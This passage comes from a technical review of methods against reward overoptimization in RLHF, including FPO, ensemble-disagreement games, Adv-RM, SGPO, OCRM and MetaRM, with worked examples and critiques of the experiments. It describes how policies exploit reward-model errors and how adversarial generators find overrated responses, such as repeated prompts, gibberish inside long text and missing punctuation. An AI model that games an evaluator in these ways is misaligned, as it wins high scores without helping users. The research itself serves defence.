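Foresight is even less reliable when people compare responses instead of rating them. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the average learned reward no longer has to match average true utility.

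The steering term also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale. In the padded-answers example, the reward is proportional to length, measured from some starting length. If people compare the policy's outputs with the reference policy's, changing the starting length does not affect any predicted comparison. But it changes the average learned reward by an amount that depends on the fitted slope, which the policy can influence.

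The reference policy leads to a slope of 0.42 per extra 50 words. A second policy gives the correct answer 50 percent of the time, the short wrong answer 30 percent and the padded answer 20 percent. Its padded answers lose so many comparisons that the slope falls to −0.19.

| Starting length | Leader's objective, reference policy | Leader's objective, 20% padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.28 | −0.71 |
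| 550 words | −3.97 | 1.18 |

The reference policy scores better if length starts at 50 words, but the policy with more padded answers scores better if it starts at 550, because a reward model that penalizes length then gives high scores to everything shorter than 550 words. Yet the padded policy's mean true utility is 0.30, compared with 0.59 for the reference policy. Ordinary policy training doesn't have this problem because it holds the reward model fixed, so a constant shift adds the same amount to every score. A developer could remove the dependence on the starting length by subtracting the reference policy's average learned reward from the leader's objective, but this wouldn't guarantee that the leader's optimum was good for people.

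### Simulations with a known utility

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the relaxed form on problems where they could calculate true utility. In the linear experiment, each response had 50 dimensions, and people cared about only three. The reward model started with small random weights on the other 47. Standard iterative training increasingly exploited these irrelevant dimensions, and true utility fell. With the relaxed correction, the policy ended close to the best response.

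The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the relaxed correction gives the policy direct access to true utility. Rearranging the learned reward and the correction gives

$$r-\gamma(r-U)\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2=(1-k)\,r+k\,U,\qquad k=\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2 .$$

In the linear experiment, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the squared length of the gradient at the target is 12, so $k=1.2$. Near the target, apart from the action cost, the policy maximizes 1.2 times the true utility minus 0.2 times the learned reward. A policy trained on true utility alone would also find the target. Gauthier and colleagues used the true utility to study the dynamics without noise from preference labels, but the experiment can't show that foresight works without access to the true utility.

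The second simulation has 10 dimensions and a neural-network reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. True utility again has a single peak. Training ran for 4,000 rounds, with 15 policy steps per round, and the reward model learned from the latest 50 responses. The standard policy at first approached the peak, then drifted away. The policy with the relaxed correction converged close to the peak, and results were similar across five random seeds. The relaxed correction also contains the true utility.

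Gauthier and colleagues then asked what causes the collapse, changing one part of the standard method at a time:

- A larger reward model, with 256 units in each hidden layer, largely eliminated the collapse.
- Increasing the number of stored responses from 1 to 500 didn't consistently help.
- Keeping every response from the whole training run allowed the standard method to approach the peak.

In this setting, therefore, leaving out the steering term led to collapse only when the reward model was also too small for the task and the training set discarded old data. The benefit of keeping old data agrees with the results of Wolf and colleagues. Using a larger reward model and keeping old data are both simpler than FPO, and neither requires the policy to anticipate anything. The ablation doesn't show how large a reward model would need to be for human preferences, which are much more complicated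 than a single peak.

The researchers also checked the assumption that the reward model's fitting loss is strongly convex, which their derivation needs so that each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model. They measured the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature at every one, so the assumption did not hold at any of them.

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix nevertheless had little effect on the direction of the correction. The resulting policy gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.956 with those computed using the inverse Hessian, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the first of the three simplifications, but it doesn't test the replacement of the average gradient $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, the step that changes the sign of the correction in the example with good and bad responses.

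### A test on a small language model

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, as the policy. The reward model was a pretrained DeBERTa network of which only the final layer, the one that turns the network's features into a score, was trainable. Training took 500 iterations, with one prompt in each:

1. The policy generated eight candidate responses of at most 32 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original Llama model generated a reference response.
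2. Standard RLHF picked the candidate with the highest learned reward. The FPO versions picked the one with the highest sum of learned reward and correction.
3. The policy trained on the chosen response, and the reward model trained on a comparison of that response with the reference response.

Because the experiment accumulated gradients over four iterations, each model received 125 updates in total.

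The frozen copy of Llama also served as a substitute for people. It rated each response by its predictability, measured as the average log-probability per token with a limit on extreme values. It therefore gives higher ratings to text much like what the policy would have written before training. Using these ratings could keep the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The ratings have no particular connection to truthfulness, which the final evaluation measured.

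Gauthier and colleagues evaluated the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared pairs of answers that were not labeled by method. The following totals combine the paper's results for factual and adversarial questions, and the win rates exclude ties.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
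| Relaxed against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed form performs clearly better, but the comparison is uneven. The relaxed form used the stand-in's preferences among all eight candidates for each prompt, while standard RLHF used them only for the chosen response. A fairer baseline would have used the same information, for instance by training the policy on whichever candidate the stand-in preferred. The experiment shows that extra preference information helps, but not whether the steering correction is a good way to use it.

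The lookahead form is the better test of FPO as a practical method, since it used no extra preferences. Its lead over standard RLHF has a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give just under 0.06. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 52.5 percent. The relaxed form also beat the lookahead form by slightly more than it beat standard RLHF. If the lookahead form were really better than standard RLHF, one would expect the opposite, but the difference between the two leads is small enough to be chance.

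These p-values account for variation between questions but not between training runs. All training used a single random seed, so another run might reverse a lead as small as the lookahead form's.

In the paper's earlier version, with a larger Llama model as judge, the relaxed form won 56.6 percent of decided comparisons with standard RLHF. The cruder correction that ignored the direction of the error won 140 comparisons and lost 135, so it was reasonable to replace it with the lookahead form.

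There is better evidence that the lookahead form estimates what it is supposed to. After the first 40 iterations, its estimate of the reward model's overconfidence had the correct sign about 93 percent of the time, with overconfident and underconfident cases weighted equally, and 99.6 percent of the time for the half of the candidates with the largest errors. This is impressive because the estimate for a new prompt comes from an update on four earlier prompts, which can only work if the reward model makes similar errors across prompts. It may have done so here partly because only one layer was learning. The correction affected training by changing which candidate the method chose in 224 of the 500 iterations.

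Some of the relaxed form's success may come from declining to answer. In the paper's sample answers, its model replies that it can't provide information about how much of the brain people use, whether any vaccines permanently modify DNA, or which conditions pangolin scales can cure. It also fails to identify the United Arab Emirates from a simple description, though both other models do. The judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements, so a cautious non-answer can beat an attempted answer. General ability didn't visibly suffer, as all three models answered about 49 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

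The study compares the trained models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them is more truthful than Llama was before training. It also omits a plot of learned reward against the stand-in's ratings, which would show whether standard RLHF had overoptimized. Training only the final layer makes the reward model's fitting problem convex, so the theory applies more closely here than it would to a fully trainable reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe the language-model experiments as a proof of concept and list the extension to non-convex reward models as future work.

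## Games that search for the evaluator's errors

FPO is designed to keep a policy away from responses that the reward model overrates. Other methods train a language model to search for such responses, so that the developer can correct the evaluator before a policy exploits it. This language model acts as the evaluator's opponent, simulating the optimization pressure that will later be applied to the evaluator.

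An opponent writes new responses that nobody has judged, so it needs an indirect way to find the evaluator's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble of preference models. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. Models trained on different data tend to agree on familiar comparisons and differ on unfamiliar ones, where errors are more likely.

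### The ensemble-disagreement game

Two language models play the game. The leader answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. The follower sees both and writes an alternative, $y'$. The disagreement score $u(x,y,y')$ is the variance of the ensemble's predicted probabilities for that pair. The follower tries to raise it and the leader tries to lower it, and each pays a KL penalty for leaving its reference policy:

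$$\min_\pi\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[u(x,y,y')\big]+\tau_L D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tau_F D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}}).$$

With positive penalty weights, the game has a unique equilibrium in closed form:

$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)=\frac{\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,e^{u(x,y,y')/\tau_F}}{Z_F(x,y)},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-v(x,y)/\tau_L},\qquad v=\tau_F\log Z_F.$$

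The follower's formula is the usual KL-penalized solution with disagreement in place of reward. The follower's best payoff against response $y$ is $v(x,y)$, and the leader shifts towards responses with low $v(x,y)$.

In the padded-answer example, suppose the disagreement score is 0.05 between the correct answer and the short wrong one, 0.4 between the correct answer and the padded one, and 0.6 between the short wrong answer and the padded one. Both players start from the original reference policy, which produces the padded answer 1 percent of the time, and both penalty weights are 0.1. At equilibrium, the follower produces the padded answer 31 percent of the time in reply to the correct answer and 75 percent of the time in reply to the short wrong one. The padded answer appears in 38 percent of pairs, up from 2 percent, so a developer who labels these pairs will quickly learn that people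 dislike it.

The leader contributes nothing to this search. If it stayed at the reference policy, the padded answer would appear in 48 percent of pairs. The follower's best reply to a given response doesn't depend on how often the leader produces that response, so in the exact solution a moving leader can only lower the follower's payoff. Formenti and colleagues include a moving leader because they expect a follower trained against a fixed leader to exploit that leader's quirks. They tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits. The follower from the full game satisfied every instruction in 35 percent of prompts, compared with 28 percent for one trained against a fixed leader. The moving leader may keep the follower's responses more sensible, but the comparison doesn't show which follower exposes more of the evaluator's errors.

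### A slow leader and a fast follower

The algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent–Ascent (SMIDA), updates both players at every step $t$. It first computes the follower's current payoff $\hat r_t(x,y)$ against each response, meaning the expected disagreement minus the follower's KL cost. The updates are then

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta_L\tau_L}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_L\tau_L}\,e^{-\eta_L\hat r_t},\qquad \omega_{t+1}\propto\omega_t^{\,1-\eta_F\tau_F}\,\omega_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_F\tau_F}\,e^{\eta_F u}.$$

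Each player mixes its current policy with its reference and then reweights the result. The step sizes must satisfy $0<\eta_L\tau_L<\eta_F\tau_F\le1$, so that the follower adapts faster and the leader faces nearly the follower's best reply. When $\eta_F\tau_F=1$, the follower reaches its optimum in one step. Formenti and colleagues prove that the leader's KL distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant times $(1-\eta_L\tau_L)^t$, and they prove the corresponding rate for the follower.

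SMIDA needs no hypergradient because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a small change in the follower's policy at its optimum has no first-order effect on the leader's objective, as with AIHF's demonstration term. Neither player would move from the equilibrium if they chose their policies simultaneously. The leader therefore gains no advantage by committing first, unlike the city that sets a bridge toll.

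The theorem covers policies stored as tables of probabilities. For language models, Formenti and colleagues use policy gradients with different learning rates for the two players. Training was often unstable, so they raised the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's from 1 to 2.5 over the first 50 steps.

### Which errors the players found

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used as an oracle in place of people, labelled pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Each of the five preference models in the ensemble started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained on about 10,000 comparisons from its own set of prompts. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble agreed with the oracle 92 percent of the time in the tenth where its models disagreed least and 59 percent in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps identify errors, but it was higher for a random error than for a random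 correct prediction only 67 percent of the time.

A simpler score, how close the ensemble's average prediction is to 50 percent, detected errors better, at 71 percent. But it would make a poor objective for the game. The follower could maximize it by copying the leader's response, since every model gives two identical responses even odds, whereas copying would bring the variance to zero.

Both players also started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained for 500 steps on 2,000 prompts. The table compares the pair before and after training, on new prompts. A comparison is "disputed" if it has more disagreement than 90 percent of the pair's comparisons before training.

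| Share of all comparisons | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Disputed, and the ensemble contradicts the oracle | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, where the oracle's preference is at least 80 to 20 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Ensemble contradicts the oracle, disputed or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both disputed and wrong. But as Formenti and colleagues acknowledge, the error rate among disputed comparisons (the bottom row) fell. It was 30 percent for the trained pair, while the figures above imply about 44 percent for the untrained pair. This matters to anyone paying for labels. Even a random sample of the untrained pair's comparisons would have contained more errors per label than the trained pair's disputed ones.

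Some of the untrained pair's errors are near-ties, which are hardly worth correcting. If only clear oracle preferences count, the error rates among disputed comparisons are closer, at roughly 22 percent for the trained pair and 26 percent for the untrained pair. The trained pair still has no advantage per label. It produces more errors per generated comparison, but generating comparisons is usually much cheaper than labelling them. The errors that a trained opponent reaches could still be more valuable if they resemble those that a policy would later exploit.

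Formenti and colleagues had the oracle label 1,600 comparisons from each pair of players, but only to count the evaluator's errors. They leave open whether correcting those errors would make the evaluator more robust. Testing this would require retraining the preference models on the labelled comparisons and then training a policy against the new ensemble, and they did neither.

### Retraining on the opponent's finds

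Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did retrain. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a single generator and two reward models: a target, $R_1$, and a second opinion, $R_2$. The generator earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and $C$ makes any response below the threshold worth less than any above it. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the generator mainly looks for responses that the second model scores very low but the target scores above average. In one test, the full method succeeded on 93 percent of prompts. The success rate fell to 16 percent when the two models were weighted equally, and to zero when the threshold was removed.

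The generator also succeeded against three of the strongest public reward models of the time. An attack counts as successful if the target ranks the generated response above another response but the judge ranks it below.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Example of an overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
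| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

Most of the errors the attack finds are real, so Bukharin and colleagues didn't pay for labels. They paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average, and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Automatic labelling wouldn't work for the disputed comparisons of Formenti and colleagues, because most of those weren't errors. The ensemble's average prediction was right in 70 percent of them.

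Policies trained against the new reward models improved over the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with standard RLHF. In the synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true utility, the gold score hardly declined late in training. This is direct evidence that adversarial search can reduce reward overoptimization.

Adv-RM raised the peak in true utility only slightly, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop standard RLHF would gain little from it. But developers can't locate the peak without access to true utility. The procedure takes 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on examples that are too similar.

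### Mistakes that every model shares

Both searches miss any error on which the models agree. Suppose five reward models in the padded-answer example all depend on length alone. Each is trained on its own sample of comparisons between the two shorter answers, and they add 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 units of reward per extra 50 words. All five then wrongly give the padded answer a better than 91 percent chance of beating either alternative. The variance of their predictions is only 0.0008 for the padded answer against the correct one, but 0.0031 for the correct answer against the short wrong one, so the follower would learn to produce the second comparison, which the ensemble already ranks correctly.

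Adv-RM would do no better here, because Bukharin and colleagues rescale their reward models to have the same mean and spread, which would make any two of these five identical.

The five preference models of Formenti and colleagues show signs of this problem. Each agreed with the oracle on 74 to 75 percent of held-out comparisons. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time, but averaging their predictions gave only 75.7 percent. Some of the shared errors may come from noise in the oracle's labels, which no ensemble could predict. Still, about five-sixths of all errors fell outside the 10 percent of comparisons on which the models disagreed most.

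Reward models with different origins should share fewer errors. The flaws that Adv-RM found in one public reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so adding a model from a different developer can expose errors that five copies of one small model might all make. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors common to all its reward models. So when the generator stops succeeding after two rounds, the target may have become robust, or both models may make the same remaining errors.

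### A worst-case distribution of preferences

Chu and colleagues protect the policy against errors in the preference data without looking for specific ones. Their framework, Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), works with the gap $\xi=h_w-h_l$, the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. A dataset gives a distribution of gaps, $\hat\alpha(\pi)$. The policy leads, and the follower replaces this distribution with the worst one nearby:

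$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\alpha:\;W_1(\alpha,\,\hat\alpha(\pi))\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}\big[\log\sigma(\xi)\big].$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average amount by which the follower must shift the gaps. SGPO's main guarantee is that the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the shifted distribution, is at most $2\epsilon$. Chu and colleagues say that DPO's regret, by contrast, grows in proportion to the shift.

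The contrast between SGPO's regret and DPO's doesn't hold. The SGPO paper defines a policy's performance on a distribution of gaps as the average of $\log\sigma(\xi)$ over that distribution. Once the distribution is fixed, this average is the same for every policy, so every policy, including DPO's, has zero regret. A lemma in the paper also shows that if gaps can take any value, the worst case equals the ordinary DPO objective minus $\epsilon$. The follower does the most damage by making a tiny fraction of the gaps extremely negative, which lowers every policy's objective by the same amount. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so SGPO and DPO have the same solution in this case.

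Chu and colleagues regard the unrestricted case as unrealistic and restrict the gaps to a bounded range in their practical algorithm, SSAPO, which breaks the exact equivalence. SSAPO first trains the policy with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. It then runs three rounds. In each round, the policy ranks its own responses to new prompts, a solver computes the worst-case gaps, and the policy trains on the reweighted pairs.

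On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SSAPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.4 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 33.3 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for DPO. With $\epsilon=0$, which removes the adversary, the Mistral model still reached 19.8 percent, so about 70 percent of its gain came from self-labelling.

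The remaining gain of less than five points is hard to separate from variation between runs. When Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the 2,000 initial labels, the Mistral model's win rate fell by about seven points, but the Llama model's rose from 33.3 to 43.7 percent. They suggest the noise acted as regularization. If corrupting the labels can raise a win rate by ten points, a gain of less than five is weak evidence that the adversary helps.

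### Two policies and cyclic preferences

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) also has a leader write a response and a follower reply to it, but the follower tries to write a response people would prefer to the leader's. The preference function is fixed, and neither player looks for errors in it. The game is meant for intransitive preferences, which no reward function can represent.

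Suppose 40 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model has to break this cycle somewhere, and the comparisons the developer collected determine where. In the sequential game, the leader picks A, which wins 40 percent of the time against its strongest rival, while B and C would win only 35 and 25 percent against theirs. The follower replies with C, which suits many of the people who disliked A.

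In tests with a half-billion-parameter model, a preference model favoured the follower's answer over the leader's 60.5 percent of the time, so a second attempt helped. But Pásztor and colleagues note that the method relies on a well-specified preference function. If that function overrates padded answers, both players will learn to write them. Formenti and colleagues show that their equations also cover this game when the probability that people prefer the follower's response replaces the disagreement score.

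### Worst case or actual policy

PARL and FPO account for how a particular policy or reward model will respond to an update. Bukharin et al. and Formenti et al. instead prepare the evaluator by having an opponent search for its errors, which is useful when the developer doesn't know which policies will later train against the evaluator. However, the opponent may find errors that no ordinary policy would reach.

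Adv-RM's experiments suggest that this happens often. As a baseline, Bukharin and colleagues over-optimized an ordinary policy by training it for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. Human judges confirmed successful attacks on the three public reward models in only 18 to 24 percent of this policy's cases, compared with 79 to 100 percent for Adv-RM's generator. The over-optimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

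Retraining on the responses the generator found still made ordinary policies more stable. Correcting extreme errors may also lower the scores of responses with milder versions of the same errors, which policies do produce. Or the extra pairs may make the reward model score unusual text lower in general. A baseline that added randomly chosen responses to other prompts also did well, which gives the second explanation some support, although Adv-RM was more stable.

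An opponent's objective also determines how relevant the errors it finds are, because a policy exploits only responses that the evaluator overrates. Adv-RM's threshold restricts the search to high-scoring responses, whereas variance is just as high when the models disagree about an underrated response. Formenti and colleagues added a bonus for replies that one chosen preference model favours, and found about as many disputed comparisons as before. SGPO's follower only shifts the gaps on existing pairs, so it can't reveal that an answer missing from the data is overrated.

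The KL penalty can bring an opponent closer to the actual policy. If the follower's reference is the policy in training, a large $\tau_F$ keeps the search among responses that the policy might soon produce. But it also makes the follower less likely to expose rare errors. In the padded-answer example, raising $\tau_F$ from 0.1 to 1 would reduce the padded answer's share of the follower's replies to less than 2 percent, whichever of the shorter answers the leader gave.

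Iterative RLHF, by contrast, labels only what the current policy produces. A fair comparison would collect the same number of human labels for the policy's own outputs as for outputs found by an opponent, retrain the evaluator on each set, train new policies against each evaluator, and measure those policies' true utility. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with standard RLHF, data augmentation, and ensembles that average rewards or penalize uncertain ones, but not with repeated retraining on fresh labels.

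## Correcting the reward model without solving a bilevel problem

Iterative RLHF is the natural alternative to a bilevel method because it also trains the reward model on the current policy's outputs. Bilevel papers have used versions of it as a baseline in experiments with simulated robots, Atari games and small language models. Other alternatives need no new labels. They reuse old comparisons, adapt the reward model to unlabelled outputs, or make the policy rely less on high reward scores.

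### How much retraining helps

In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in each round, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. One variant fitted each reward model only to the newest comparisons, so its fourth reward model had no more training data than its first. Any difference between the two therefore came from which policy had written the responses. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the reference policy, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policy's stayed positive.

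The advantage of pooling the comparisons from all rounds was largest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But the pooled dataset was also four times as large by the last round, and more data reduces overoptimization whatever its source. To separate the two effects, one would have to collect all four rounds' labels on the reference policy's outputs, and Wolf and colleagues did not include that design.

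Besides average scores, they used a statistic that compares the whole distribution of learned rewards with that of gold rewards. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy had gone far enough from the reference policy.

### When retraining doesn't settle

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out what happens if the rounds continue indefinitely. They study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that also has no separate reward model. IPO maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a sampling distribution, minus a KL penalty. If $p_t(y)$ is that probability for response $y$ in round $t$, the next policy is

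$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p_t(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, control how strongly each round depends on the last. The reference policy for the next round is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight $\alpha$, and the original reference policy. The sampling distribution draws a fraction $\lambda$ of its responses from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

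If the process settles, $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big).$$

Letting the reference follow the policy therefore has the same end result as keeping it fixed and reducing the penalty weight from $\beta$ to $\beta(1-\alpha)$. Suppose people prefer the better of two responses 75 percent of the time, the original reference policy produces each half the time, and $\beta=0.25$. With a fixed reference, the final policy produces the better response 73 percent of the time. With $\alpha=0.9$, it does so more than 99.99 percent of the time. With $\alpha=1$, the effective penalty weight is zero, and the policy loses all its variety over the rounds.

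Chen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. It differs from reward overoptimization because their equations use people's true preference probabilities, and the surviving response is the one people prefer. The harm is lost variety, unless the comparisons contain errors, in which case the policy can collapse onto a bad response just as easily. Chen and colleagues also say that sampling more from the current policy strengthens the collapse. Their theorem only partly supports this, because its lower bound on concentration depends on $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ and so weakens once $\lambda$ exceeds one half. In the example with two responses, $\lambda$ has no effect.

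If preferences run in a circle, the process may never settle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. Producing all three equally often is a resting point, but the policy moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

With $a=0.25$, a fixed reference and all samples from the current policy, oscillation begins when $\beta$ falls below 0.14. With $\alpha=0.9$, the threshold rises to 0.33. Drawing half the samples from a fixed source halves both thresholds, which is a reason to keep using some old data.

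To see how often this might occur, Chen and colleagues built preference tables for groups of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on several attributes. For each pair, they picked one attribute at random and turned the score difference into a preference probability. Cycles were rare, even though switching attributes between pairs can create them. Oscillation grew with $\alpha$ and with $\lambda/\beta$ across the 118 tables that contained cycles, and variety shrank across 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking. The simulations iterate the equations without training a language model.

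Wolf and colleagues' results fit this analysis. When they continued from the previous round's policy and used it as the new reference, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$, the policy lost entropy, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original reference policy corresponds to $\alpha=0$.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get the benefit of fresh comparisons without collecting any. Their method, OCRM, treats the problem purely as distribution mismatch. The developer wants the reward model that fits best on the current policy's outputs but has comparisons only of the reference policy's. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each old comparison by how much more often it would occur under the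 current policy $\pi$:

$$w=\frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the person's choice between two given responses don't depend on the policy, so they cancel. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to each response.

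Suppose the reference policy produces response A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and the current policy produces each half the time. A pair with one of each gets a weight of $0.25/0.09$, or about 2.8. Such pairs made up 18 percent of the original draws, and weighting raises their share to 50 percent, the same as under the current policy. But the fitted reward doesn't change, because every comparison of A with B has the same weight.

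Reweighting matters only when the reward model can't fit all the compared pairs at once. In the padded-answer example, a reward based on length can't fit all three. With unlimited comparisons from the reference policy, repeated reweighting would reach the same stable point as fresh labels, with a mean true utility of 0.61. But the developer had only thirty comparisons, none with the padded answer. All thirty get equal weights, and the mean true utility stays at 0.04.

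If the data had included one comparison between the padded and correct answers, the fit would have depended heavily on it, because under the overoptimized policy it would count as much as 148 comparisons between the two shorter answers. This is the variance problem of importance weighting. It worsens as responses get longer, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the policy makes every token in two 50-token responses 10 percent more likely, the weight on the pair is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. When that weight doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the sampling-error term the same.

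They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, which lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias. In the language-model experiments, the power was 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4 percent more than before. A second adjustment, which compares the current policy with a mixture of the two policies, limits large weights further. The resulting reward model is close to one fitted without any weights.

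Even so, the full method did well. It refits the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results, shown here as win rates against reference responses:

| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
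| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

GRPO, used here for the largest model, is a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Only the first row's results are averages over several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, OCRM still won 70.4 percent of comparisons, compared with 57.0 percent for PPO.

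An ablation suggests that most of the gain came from changing the KL reference rather than from correcting the reward model. In a single-seed run, PPO had a win rate of 59.6 percent, and changing the reference without touching the reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. OCRM reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three, so the new reference alone accounts for about two-thirds of the largest improvement. Weakening the KL penalty didn't match OCRM, so the path the policy takes during training seems to matter as well as where it ends up.

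The remaining gain need not come from the weights either. Even with almost equal weights, a refitted reward model will make somewhat different random errors from the first, so a policy that has exploited the old errors may lose its advantage. Refitting with exactly equal weights, which means a power of zero, would test this. The main comparison of settings covers only powers from 0.001 to 0.03 and shows no trend.

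The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a toy problem with a two-dimensional action, where Ackermann and colleagues used no flattening. Standard training stalled, while the reweighted version came close to the optimum in three stages. But a language model's outputs have far more dimensions and overlap much less between policies.

### Adapting to outputs that nobody has labelled

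Unlike OCRM, MetaRM uses the current policy's outputs, although it has no labels for them. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (AAAI 2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues observe that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses as PPO proceeds. They interpret this as a loss of discrimination caused by distribution mismatch, but it could also mean that the responses have become more alike.

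For several responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ by the current policy to one prompt, they measure separation by

$$J(\theta)=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i)-r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big).$$

Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute $J$ on a batch of the current policy's responses.
2. Move the reward parameters temporarily in the direction that increases $J$, to $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$.
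3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at $\theta'$, on the original human comparisons.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters $\theta$.

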